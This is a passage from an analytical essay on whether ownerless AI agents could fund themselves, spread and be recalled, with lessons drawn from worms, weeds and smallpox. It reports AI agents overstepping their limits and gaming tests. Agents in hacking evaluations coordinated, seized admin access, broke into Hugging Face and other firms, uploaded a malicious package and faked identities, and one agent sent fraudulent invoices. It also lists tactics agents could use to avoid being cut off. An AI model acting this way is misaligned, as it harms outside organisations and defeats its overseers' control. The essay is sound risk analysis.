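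This calculation is rough, because the budgets are upper limits and the projects a model completes may not be worth the average amount. But Fable 5 would break even on average projects with a success rate of 24%, which isn't far off if progress continues at close to its recent pace. Newer models already do well on other tests of professional work. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 tasks with outcomes that evaluators can verify, lists a top pass rate of 45.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The open-weight Kimi 3.1 Pro scored 43.4%. The two benchmarks aren't comparable. However, the small gap between these two models matters because an ownerless agent would probably have to use an open-weight model.

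Freelancers also have to find clients, agree with them on what the work should be and judge when it is good enough. The index doesn't test how well agents deal with clients. The Center for AI Safety found that an AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25%. An agent without an owner would have to rely on a judge like that to check its work before sending it to a client. If its judgment were as lenient, the agent would deliver a lot of work that nobody would pay for.

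The agents in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) had much more trouble finding customers. Seven leading models each received $300, a computer, a bank account and the instruction to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they sent 2,797 emails, attracted 11 real visitors and earned nothing from customers. Running the models cost about $2,800 and their purchases cost $360, a total of about $150 per agent per day. An earlier attempt, Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, gave one agent an existing phone app to grow. After a day the app had five more users and no new revenue, and the agent had lost $447.

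Three days is very little time to start a business, and most people would also have earned nothing. The agents also earned nothing partly because the researchers intervened. When an email service blocked one agent, Qwen 3.8, the agent sent strangers 50 invoices, worth $12,350, for work they hadn't ordered. The researchers stopped it and voided the invoices, so nobody knows how many recipients would have paid. Qu and colleagues had warned that agents under pressure to earn might drift into illegal or borderline work if it paid better, and this agent did so in less than three days.

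Other agents already handle a lot of money without necessarily making any. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 agents that traded real cryptocurrency, supplied by their users, for 21 days in a market of 12 meme coins. Trading is also a poor way to fund a growing population of agents, because when agents trade mostly with one another, one agent's profit is largely another's loss.

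Some agents do have paying customers. On a platform called iLands, agents need credits to stay active and go dormant when they run out. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'*, Bronsdon (2026) describes paying one of them, called Sarah Kelly, for an article about its costs. According to the agent's article, a day of activity costs a few hundred to a few thousand credits, at about a thousand to the dollar, so the $8 would keep it active for at least a few days. But Bronsdon was paying for the novelty of an agent that earns its own running costs, and that novelty will wear off once thousands of agents are sending the same email. Another agent, Pip, never answered Bronsdon after a post about it got more than a million views. Bronsdon suspects that it received so many messages that it ran out of credits.

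### Spore.fun and other attempts

Some projects try to build self-funding agents. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes an early example, a program without a language model that ran on a test network in 2022. Its creators wanted artificial agents that live for themselves and not as tools for people. But currency on a test network is worthless, so the program didn't have to earn anything of value.

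The best-known project is Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong of the Phala Network launched in 2024. Hu and Rong (2025) study it in *Spore in the Wild* as an experiment in open-ended evolution, in which new forms keep appearing, as they do among living things. Earlier simulations such as Tierra and Avida ran in closed worlds and usually stalled after a burst of novelty. Spore.fun's agents instead deal with real markets and social media.

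Each agent creates and promotes a cryptocurrency token. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), an agent can have two offspring when its token's fully diluted valuation (the token's price multiplied by the total number of tokens) reaches $500,000. Token holders vote on what the offspring will be like. Phala, which hosts the agents, says that profitability determines whether an agent survives and that unsuccessful agents destroy themselves.

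This breeding rule is a demanding version of the growth condition. If each agent has only one chance to produce its two offspring, a line can last only if more than half of its agents reach the threshold. A token's valuation is also not income, because a handful of small purchases can make it worth $500,000 on paper, and the agent would find it hard to sell many tokens without lowering the price. The agents' survival depends on speculators, who could lose interest in all of them at the same time.

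Hu and Fangting report that some Spore.fun agents survived and others went extinct, that they exploited quirks of the platforms they used, and that their descendants began to behave differently from one another. This is evidence that a population of agents can vary and face selection outside a laboratory, but it is much weaker evidence that nobody could stop them. The agents run in trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's owner can't look into. This keeps an agent's keys secret, but the owner can still unplug the machine.

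Automaton, an open-source project, has a similar weakness. Its creator, Sigil, describes an automaton as a self-improving and self-replicating agent that needs no human operator, and adds, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." But Sigil reports buying more servers for Conway Cloud, the hosting service that goes with the project. An automaton that paid for its own hosting there would reach level 2 at most, because Sigil could shut down the servers.

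### Agents made of small text files

Agents like OpenClaw can copy themselves much more easily than the systems in the replication experiments, because they call a commercial model over the internet and don't need to copy the model itself. A few text files, often about 50 kilobytes in total, hold everything that sets one OpenClaw agent apart from another, such as its personality, instructions and memories. These files are about a twenty-millionth of the size of a trillion-parameter model and take less than a second to send. The rest of the software is free to download.

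A user who asks such an agent to copy itself to a rented server might find the copy running the next morning. The agent needs only the user's login for a hosting company, and some companies offer small servers for free. Current models can do this, so the copying rate could be far higher than 0.20 a day. Text files are also easy to edit, so copies could soon differ enough for selection to act on them.

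But the company that runs the model can see which account each request comes from, and closing that account stops every copy that uses it, however much their text files differ. This is the most serious shared weakness in any of these agents.

The agents could try to avoid being cut off by opening many accounts or splitting suspicious tasks into requests that look harmless. Qu and colleagues list services that already accept cryptocurrency for access to language models, so an agent may not need a bank account. It could also switch to an open-weight model, and defenders would then need the cooperation of many hosting companies instead of one. But the agents would still depend on someone else's hardware, and their requests could reveal them. A population that began with text files would be hard to cut off only if it also learned to run its own models, which would bring back all the costs of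 hardware.

### Would costs and competition keep ownerless agents rare?

The case for expecting few ownerless agents is strongest for lawful work. Suppose an ownerless agent competes with an identical agent owned by a company. The company's agent only has to earn its running costs, c, while the ownerless agent has to earn c + μS for its population to replace the copies that defenders remove. If competition drives prices down to running costs, as Ball expects, the company's agent stays in business and the ownerless population shrinks. The company's agent may also have access to better models, and its customers can sue the company if the work is bad.

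An ownerless agent would therefore need an advantage over its competitors. It could use stolen hardware, or pay for its compute with donations from people who like the idea of agents without owners. It could also do work that legitimate companies refuse, such as fraud. Crime is a bigger concern than donations, because legitimate companies' agents wouldn't compete for that work and the profits could be high. The agent would still have to buy compute with the money, and a hosting company that checked its customers' identities could refuse to sell to it, though other hosting companies might not check.

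Competition would limit the population even in crime, though not necessarily to a small number. If a type of fraud brought in $1 million a day and each copy needed $39 a day, as in the earlier example, the fraud could support about 25,600 copies. If defenders raised the removal rate from 0.15 to 0.50 a day, each copy would need $74 a day, and the number would fall to about 13,500. Both numbers are small compared with the tens of millions of agents that current hardware could run, but still large enough to keep defenders busy.

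Falling prices would help ownerless agents less than they would help agents run by companies. If running costs fell by nine-tenths, to $2.40 a day, a company's agent could charge a tenth as much. If the removal rate and the cost of starting a new copy stayed the same, an ownerless agent would still need $17.40 a day, including $15 to replace lost copies. As compute gets cheaper, the number of ownerless agents would therefore depend less on running costs and more on how quickly people find and remove them.

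## What happened when AI agents reached systems they were not meant to?

How quickly people can remove unwanted agents depends first on how quickly they notice them. Several accidents in 2026 provide evidence of how long an agent can go unnoticed. During security tests, agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into computers that belonged to other organisations. None of these agents is known to have copied itself, so the accidents are much weaker evidence of how fast agents would spread.

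### Four types of rogue activity

The researcher Oliver Sourbut sorts rogue activity into four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and infiltration from inside. Going by the names, an agent breaks in when it enters someone else's system, and breaks out when it gets outside the environment its operator put it in. It escapes fully when it runs on hardware its developer doesn't control. Infiltration means that an agent with a legitimate place inside an organisation misuses its access.

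The distinction matters because a developer can switch off a server to stop an agent that has broken into a hundred companies, but not one that has fully escaped. In all the 2026 accidents, agents broke in. OpenAI's agents also broke out, whereas Anthropic's had an internet connection that somebody had left open by mistake. None of the agents fully escaped.

The case closest to infiltration was at OpenAI, where agents took control of part of the company's research network, though they started from a test environment rather than a trusted job. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that small unauthorised deployments of agents inside AI companies were plausible but unlikely to survive an active investigation.

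### The attack on Hugging Face

Dean Ball opened his argument that ownerless agents are inevitable with the best-known of these accidents. OpenAI and METR each published a detailed account of it on August 26, 2026. OpenAI's was a technical report, which it summarized in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR's was *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

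OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to attack a practice program through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Each worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was supposed to have no contact with the internet or other agents. But the sandboxes shared a server from which agents could install software. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and had never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off.

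The trouble had started two months earlier, in May, when an agent in training left a note on the shared server asking other agents for a missing file, according to OpenAI. More agents found the notes and added their own, and by May 26 some had used the server to reach the internet. An OpenAI team saw both the notes and the internet access, but the people who later led the incident response didn't know about the notes. On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm about the test, and the staff on call advised that it could continue. On July 4 the agents' heavy use crashed the server. OpenAI then discovered that agents had obtained administrator access. It rebuilt the server, which erased the agents' notes, and allowed testing to resume on July 7.

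The agents were leaving each other messages again within about 20 hours. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of them, and METR found that roughly 1,200 joined the new message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents soon found a way to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and came to believe that a grader would also check how they had obtained each flag. They went to Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about this grader. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags days earlier, and the attack did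 not improve their scores.

On July 10 an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. The next day agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. Less than 13 hours after that, they had administrator-level control over several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the attacking agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators. METR suspects that some outside process killed them, but doesn't know what it was. OpenAI hadn't yet noticed the attack, so this was probably luck. Hugging Face ended the attack on July 13 by locking out the remaining agents, and announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose agents they were.

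OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. It realized that the agents were its own only on July 20, after an alert about other agents that had gained administrator access inside OpenAI. In its first public statement, OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the activity. But according to the later timeline, Hugging Face had cut the agents off a week before OpenAI knew whose they were, and 55 days had passed since agents first got onto the internet without permission.

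### Switching off a model that never left home

As Ball pointed out, the weights stayed on OpenAI's hardware throughout. The agents sent commands to machines elsewhere, and they used a server rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal as a base. They also planted a small control program at Hugging Face that checked for new instructions every five seconds. But the model that wrote those instructions ran at OpenAI, and without it the program would receive no new ones. So OpenAI could stop all the agents by acting on its own systems.

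Even so, OpenAI took nine days to find the last version of the model that anyone has reported. On July 20, it began shutting down the test, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. By July 23, staff reported that they had stopped all work with that family of research models and locked down the weights. On July 29, they found one more version, which had seen little use, and shut that down too. The conditions were close to the easiest imaginable for a recall, since a small number of employees used the model, it ran on the company's own machines, and there is no report of an agent resisting.

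Stopping the agents also didn't remove what they had left behind. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model used keys the earlier agents had abandoned to regain administrator access. Notes also allowed a project to continue after the agent that began it had stopped, without any transfer of model weights. The agent that started the main message board passed its findings to a newcomer with a larger budget, which then organised hundreds of other agents. Erasing the notes in early July hadn't been enough either, since OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents were using the first message board. A thorough recall would have to deal with the instances, their notes and the habits that later models had learned.

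Agents' notes would be harder to remove if they were on somebody else's computer. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Cleaning up OpenAI's own servers would not have removed those messages. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Simon Willison (2026), thinks agents with different owners have the ingredients of a worm if they can influence one another through email and shared documents, as OpenAI's agents did through a shared server. Such a worm would spread instructions without copying the models' weights. Each company could switch off its own agents but not those of other companies.

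OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones that no developer can withdraw, to reach similar abilities soon.

### Did the agents want to survive?

No evidence from the Hugging Face attack suggests that the agents had a drive to survive. They did not try to copy themselves. According to METR, some agents that were running low on budget agreed to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the results could help the others. Several crashed their own runs this way.

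This is reassuring about individual agents, but less so about groups. Hendrycks compared agents that sacrifice themselves for similar agents to worker bees, and the comparison fits surprisingly well here. A group of such agents can persist even though its members are expendable. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some time when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and went along partly because they were inclined to help their peers.

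METR's conclusions about motive are somewhat uncertain. Its team had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long or close to it. The team had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Still, the motive that METR found in the agents' reasoning fits both their actions and the wider record. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers many incidents in which agents overstepped their limits or deceived people to finish a hard task, but METR knew of none outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power.

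### Anthropic's search through its own records

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic looked for similar cases in about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. On July 30 it announced three incidents. In August, a fourth incident, from January, turned up in transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

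All four cases happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside firm. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* identifies the firm in the first three as Irregular. The instructions wrongly stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access. In each run, a single instance worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

- Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. It recognised that the real company was real, assumed that it was part of the exercise anyway, and broke into its website.
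- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software written in Python. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so that it was online, and one of them gave the model a way into a security company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then realised that its target had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.
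- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, found that it couldn't, and went on to break into other organisations' systems.

Anthropic found no goals beyond the exercises and no attempt to coordinate with other agents. In the Opus 4.6 case, the agent had tried to quit, which is almost the opposite of resisting shutdown. But the Mythos 5 case shows how an ordinary task can lead an agent to look for money. The model needed an email address to register on PyPI, and it sought a phone number to get one, but the number cost money. It tried payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency before it found a free email service. An agent that needed to pay for its own hosting would have to look for money in much the same way, but it would also have to obtain it and keep obtaining it.

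Nobody noticed these incidents at the time. The earliest of the three announced in July happened in April, and Axios reports that the two affected organisations Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't detected anything. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

### Meta, Google and the UK's testers

In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had accessed the internet during a security test and exploited a flaw in another company's service. The security company Aviatrix attributes the incident to a configuration mistake by Irregular, the firm involved in Anthropic's cases. Simonnet writes in *The Rise of Rogue AI Agents* that Meta also failed to notice the incident and learned of it from a testing partner. Google later confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies.

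The UK's AI Security Institute also had an accident while testing models from other developers. Scientific American reports that most of the unsanctioned behaviour came from an agent running on Mythos 5. According to Techdirt, the agent invented several human identities to persuade a real programmer to accept malicious code into a public project. The institute's own security alert detected the agent.

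| Incident | What the agents were pursuing | Did they copy themselves? | Who noticed first? | Where could people stop them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | A pass on a hacking test | No | Hugging Face, within about two days of the break-in | OpenAI's servers |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Flags in hacking exercises | No | Anthropic, months later | Anthropic's servers |
| Meta | A security test | Not as far as is known | A testing partner | Meta's servers |
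| Google | A security test | Not as far as is known | Unclear | Google's servers |
| UK AI Security Institute | A hacking challenge | Not as far as is known | The institute | The institute's test environment |

The entries for Meta and Google in the last column assume that the models ran on their developers' servers, as closed models normally do.

### Is "rogue" the wrong word?

Many people object to calling these agents rogue. Glyn Moody, writing in Techdirt, considers the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and hides the real issues. The security expert Alan Woodward said no when Scientific American asked him whether OpenAI's agents had run amok. On this view, companies told models to hack, turned off their safeguards and didn't secure the test environment properly, so the hacking that followed was hardly a rebellion.

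The objection is right about motive, since every agent whose reasoning investigators have published was trying to complete its assignment. But "rogue" still fits as Ball uses it, to mean only that nobody authorised the agent's actions. Bad configuration explains how Claude got online, but OpenAI's agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws.

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept writing that the internet it saw was a simulation. By September, Anthropic had come to attribute Claude's behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning that favoured continuing the task. Researchers had rerun the Mythos 5 incident from various points, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence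 was unambiguous. The research model that stopped on its own may have done so by chance, because it continued the attack in most reruns. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

The argument about motive matters little for recall, though. An agent that spreads because it misunderstood an exercise is as hard to notice and remove as one that spreads because it wants to live. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* makes a similar argument. In 2025 the institute ran two exercises that simulated a loss of control at an AI company, and found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. In *Going rogue*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the Hugging Face attack the clearest warning shot so far.

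If one of these agents had been able to copy itself, and its copies had doubled every two weeks with nobody removing them, there would have been about 90 copies by the time Anthropic found the April incident three months later. By the time it found the January incident, seven months later, there would have been more than 30,000. At the speed of the Toronto worm, which doubled about every day and a half, one copy would have become more than a hundred in the 11 days between the agents' return to the internet on July 8 and OpenAI's alert.

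A spreading population would probably not stay hidden for seven months, because each new host gives somebody another chance to notice it. Hugging Face caught a noisy attack in about two days. But two of the organisations that Claude broke into noticed nothing, and Anthropic discovered those break-ins later only because it had kept records of what its models did. If an agent were running on someone else's hardware, its developer would have no transcripts to search. People would have to find it from the outside, as Hugging Face did, and then work out where else it was running.

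## What do past efforts to recall things that spread or were copied show?

People have tried many times to find and remove every copy of something that was spreading. Their targets have included computer worms, a leaked AI model, a program on a blockchain, weeds, rats and a virus. In several cases they stopped the harm within days but were still dealing with the copies years later.

### Worms and botnets

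The first worm to spread widely on the internet was one of the easiest to get rid of. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released it in November 1988. By a common but rough estimate, it reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the network. It could run on only two types of machine, and restarting a computer removed it because it existed only in memory. Programmers circulated fixes within about a day, and the worm was mostly gone within several days. The internet was then small enough that many of the people who ran it knew one another.

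Twenty years later, the Windows worm Conficker was much harder to remove. In October 2008, a month before the worm appeared, Microsoft had fixed the flaw it used. But about 30% of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review for the US Department of Homeland Security. Every day, each infected machine tried to contact 250 new web addresses for instructions. The worm's author needed to register only one, so security companies, researchers and the bodies that manage web addresses formed a group to block all 250. The author then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day. The group had less than three weeks to prepare, but largely kept the author from controlling the infected machines.

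The group said its biggest failure was not cleaning those machines. Chapman (2011) reported in *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers* that the worm was still on more than five million computers in January 2011. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) tracked it in 62 countries in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* and found that infections had typically peaked around the end of 2010. Infections then fell by 37% a year in the median country, and nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the outbreak.

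A decline of 37% a year is about 0.13% a day, far slower than the removal rates of 5% to 40% a day in the earlier worked example. At that pace, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one. The actual cleaning rate was somewhat higher than the net decline, because the worm was still reinfecting some machines. But its author had abandoned it, so nobody was working against the clean-up.

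Several governments had set up centres to help internet providers find and warn customers with infected computers. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that countries with these centres cleaned up Conficker faster. Providers may have decided that contacting customers about a worm nobody controlled wasn't worth the cost. But the infected computers were still vulnerable to other attacks. Between 6% and 15% of the internet addresses with GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous infection, also had Conficker, depending on how the researchers matched them.

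WannaCry, a worm that locked people's files and demanded payment, spread much faster. On the day it broke out in May 2017, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, known as MalwareTech, registered a web address he had found in its code. The worm turned out to check this address and shut down if it got an answer. MalwareTech's *How to accidentally stop a global cyber attacks* (2017) describes how he confirmed this by showing that the worm locked his test machine when the address was blocked but not when it was reachable.

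*WannaCry* (2017), by Hutchins's employer Kryptos Logic, estimates that the worm disrupted a few hundred thousand computers before he registered the address. Another two to three million caught it afterwards but were not disrupted. The worm's author probably created this kill switch by mistake, and may have meant it to detect when researchers were studying the worm.

Hutchins and his colleagues then had to keep the address online. Attackers flooded it with traffic, and police seized two of the servers in France because they thought the address was helping the worm, according to Pixel Envy's *WannaCry, Two Years Later*. Two years after the outbreak, the kill switch was still stopping about 60 million attempts by the worm to run in one month. As with Conficker, the clean-up may have been slower because the remaining infections did no harm. Kryptos Logic suspected that many owners saw no damage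 and so thought their unpatched computers were safe.

Emotet was a botnet that criminals used to install other malicious software. It infected about 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and January 2021, according to the US Department of Justice. That January, authorities from eight countries took control of its infrastructure, as Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) announced. They then sent the infected machines an update that made Emotet uninstall itself on April 25. The update reached roughly a million computers, according to SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation*.

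Emotet was back by November. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* reported that another botnet, TrickBot, was installing it on machines TrickBot had already infected. Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* later counted about 130,000 infected machines, less than a tenth of the earlier total.

Defenders made Conficker and WannaCry harmless without removing every copy. They came much closer to removing every running copy of Emotet, but some of the people behind it still had the code and a way to spread it.

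The Conficker worm was fairly easy to neutralise because it depended on its author for new instructions. An agent that runs its own model can decide what to do without instructions, so cutting it off from its creator would achieve little. Cutting agents off would work much better if they depended on one company's closed model.

### A leaked model and a program nobody could switch off

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them from other users' computers. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted copies or links, but these didn't affect copies people had already saved. Within about a week of the leak, a programmer had released software that could run the smaller versions on a laptop. In July, Meta released a better model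 that almost anyone could download, which left little reason to keep trying to remove copies of the old one.

Nobody knows how many copies people made of LLaMA's leaked weights, and no search could have found the ones on private disks. The leak is strong evidence that a developer can't recall weights once many people have them. It is weaker evidence that running agents can't be recalled, because they use electricity and send network traffic that people can look for.

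Blockchains make even running programs hard to stop. The DAO, an investment fund in the form of a program on the Ethereum blockchain, raised about $150 million in 2016. That June, an attacker exploited a flaw in the program to take about a third of the money. Nobody could simply switch the program off, because thousands of computers with different owners were running it and had to agree on the results. But The DAO's rules prevented the attacker from withdrawing the money for about a month.

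In July, most of the network switched to new software that returned the money to investors. A minority objected that nobody should be able to rewrite the record, and kept running the old version, which still exists as Ethereum Classic and where the theft was never reversed. The majority had an unusually strong reason to act, since The DAO held about a seventh of all the currency on Ethereum. When a different flaw froze roughly $150 million of other people's money in 2017, Ethereum's users couldn't agree to intervene again.

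Hu and Fangting compare ownerless agents on a blockchain to feral animals, but argue that the state can kill feral animals as a last resort and has no such option on an unchangeable network. The DAO suggests that this is slightly overstated, because a large enough majority can change the network. But changing the network would be a very disruptive way to stop one agent, and almost useless against a thousand agents that kept appearing at new addresses. An agent also needs a language model, and people could still shut down the hardware that runs the model.

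### Weeds, rats and smallpox

Ecologists have much better statistics on removal than computer scientists do. In a chapter of Veitch and Clout's *Turning the Tide* (2002), Rejmánek and Pitcairn examine 53 weed infestations that California tried to eradicate between 1972 and 2000. Officials counted an infestation as eradicated only after they had found none of the weed for three years in a row.

| Area of the infestation | Eradicated | Still in progress | Share eradicated | Average hours spent on eradicated infestations | Average hours spent on those in progress |
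|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 hectares | 13 | 2 | 87% | 63 | 174 |
| 0.1 to 1 hectare | 3 | 4 | 43% | 180 | 277 |
| 1 to 100 hectares | 5 | 9 | 36% | 1,496 | 1,577 |
| 100 to 1,000 hectares | 3 | 10 | 23% | 1,845 | 17,194 |
| Over 1,000 hectares | 0 | 4 | 0% | None eradicated | 42,751 |

In the three successful weed removals covering more than 100 hectares, the weeds were so sparse that crews had to treat less than one hectare each time. A small number of agents spread across many hosts might also be removable, but only if someone could search every host.

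*When are eradication campaigns successful?* (Pluess, Cannon and colleagues, 2012) compares 136 campaigns against insects, other invertebrates, weeds and plant diseases. About half succeeded. The size of the infestation also mattered most in this study. Local campaigns did better than regional or national ones, and the speed of the response had no statistically significant effect.

Later that year, many of the same researchers studied 173 campaigns and did find an effect of speed. In Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues (2012), *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns*, two-thirds of campaigns succeeded if the infested area was below 4,905 hectares. Above that size, 47% succeeded if they started within 11 months of someone noticing the problem, and 15% if they started later. These cut-offs are the ones that best separated successes from failures in this data, so the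 exact numbers may not hold elsewhere. Acting quickly probably helps largely because it catches an infestation while it is small.

Animals on islands are much easier to eradicate than weeds. The January study by Pluess and colleagues cites a database that lists 784 successful and 88 failed campaigns against island vertebrates, such as rats. Only 13% of attempts to eradicate weeds in the Galápagos Islands succeeded. One reason is that seeds can lie dormant in the soil for years, while rats have to keep eating. An AI model's weights can also sit unused on a disk for years, and they don't deteriorate as seeds do.

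People have also become better at eradication. By 2002, they were clearing Norway rats from New Zealand islands of up to 11,000 hectares, more than a thousand times larger than the first islands they had cleared some 40 years earlier. But opposition can stop an eradication, as it did in Italy when animal-rights campaigners halted the eradication of a small population of grey squirrels. Veitch and Clout expected that later efforts to control the squirrels would kill many more of them. Hu and Fangting think some ownerless agents would find defenders too, as the wild horses of the American West have.

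Partial removal can be worth the effort. A 45-year campaign in North and South Carolina against witchweed, a plant that feeds on the roots of crops, cost more than $250 million and reduced the infested area from two million hectares to 2,800. *Management inputs, site conditions, and fire history shape outcomes*, a 2026 study of invasive plants, argues that control without eradication can stop further spread and help native plants recover.

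Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated. In 1967 it still infected at least ten million people a year. The last natural case was in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980. The virus had no animal hosts, its rash made most patients easy to recognise, and the same vaccine worked against every strain. It also spread slowly enough for health workers to vaccinate the people around each patient. Countries without smallpox helped pay for the campaign, partly because eradication would let them stop vaccinating.

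Even smallpox is not completely gone, because two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still keep samples of the virus. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, a woman in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox after the virus escaped from a laboratory there. Scientists have since published the virus's full genetic sequence, so destroying the samples wouldn't destroy that information.

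### What the successes had in common

The table compares these cases on five features that should make removal easier. A reservoir is a place where copies survive that defenders can't reach, and from which the copies can spread again.

| Case | Early detection? | Central point of control? | Uniform weakness? | No reservoir? | Willingness to pay? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly gone within days |
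| Conficker | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No | Only to neutralise it | Neutralised, but still on nearly a million machines six years later |
| WannaCry | Yes | Yes, by accident | Yes | No | Only to neutralise it | Neutralised, but still trying to run two years later |
| Emotet | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Removed from most machines, but back within a year |
| LLaMA's weights | Yes | No | No | No | Not for long | Never recalled |
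| The DAO | Yes | Only a majority of the network | A single program | No | Yes, once | Stopped on the main network only |
| Weeds on less than 0.1 hectares | Yes | No | Yes | Only seeds in a known place | Yes | 87% eradicated |
| Smallpox | No | No | Yes | Yes, outside laboratories | Yes | Eradicated in nature |

These are a few well-known cases, not a random sample, so they can't show how much each feature matters. Still, people eradicated smallpox without early detection or a central point of control, even though it had been infecting humans for many centuries. A central point of control helped defenders neutralise computer worms quickly but didn't eliminate them. In the populations that were eliminated, all members shared a weakness, there was no large reservoir, and somebody was willing to pay until the work was finished.

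### Where AI agents differ

Saved copies of an open-weight model's weights are a reservoir for any agent built on it, so people can't eliminate such agents as completely as they eliminated smallpox in nature. A recall could still stop all the running copies, but people would have to keep watching for new ones, much as Hutchins's colleagues had to keep the WannaCry address online.

Agents could also adapt to removal much faster than worms or weeds. Conficker's author had to write and release a new version to get around the working group, whereas a capable agent might change its methods within hours. WannaCry's kill switch was useful for years because the copies could not remove it. An agent that learned why other copies were shutting down might remove the cause and warn the rest. People who eradicate rats face a mild version of this problem, because a rat that survives a small dose of poison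 may avoid the bait afterwards. Veitch and Clout's conditions for success include putting the entire population at risk from the removal method, and this would matter even more with agents that share what they learn.

The biological statistics are a poor guide to how much time people would have to contain AI agents. A campaign that starts 11 months after someone notices a beetle may still be early, but the Toronto worm doubled about every day and a half. *Successful Eradication of the Asian Longhorn Beetle, Anoplophora glabripennis, from North-Eastern Italy* lists traits that make a pest easier to eradicate, including slow reproduction, slow spread, easy detection at low numbers and a narrow range of hosts. Agents might have only the last of these, and only if their models need powerful machines.

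The main advantage defenders would have against AI agents, and lacked against Conficker, is that the agents need expensive hardware. Conficker could survive for years on old computers because it cost their owners almost nothing. A large model takes up chips that their owner could use or rent out, so the owner has a good reason to check what is running on them.

In a later study, Pluess and colleagues found that 92% of eradication campaigns in greenhouses succeeded. They suggest that greenhouse owners act quickly because their crops are valuable. A data centre is like a greenhouse in this respect, while neglected household devices are more like open country. If a worm carrying its own small AI model spread among TV boxes, few owners would ever clean them, and many of the copies, though slow and weak, might last until people threw the boxes away.

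## Could people be unable to switch agents off even if every system had a switch?

People could come to rely on AI agents too much to switch them off, even if every system had a switch. Suppose every agent runs in a known data centre, shuts down when told to and has no interest in its own survival. A recall would be technically easy, but people might still not order one. They might have lost the staff who used to do the agents' work, or fear losing customers to a rival. Users might object, and the agents might advise against a shutdown if officials consulted them.

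### How often people stop harmful AI systems

In February 2026, a man lay trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station for more than 20 minutes while passengers walked past a marked stop button, as the legal scholar Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026). The man later died. Perez also studied 1,213 incidents from a public database of harm involving AI. In 972 of them, about 80%, nothing interrupted the system while it was doing harm.

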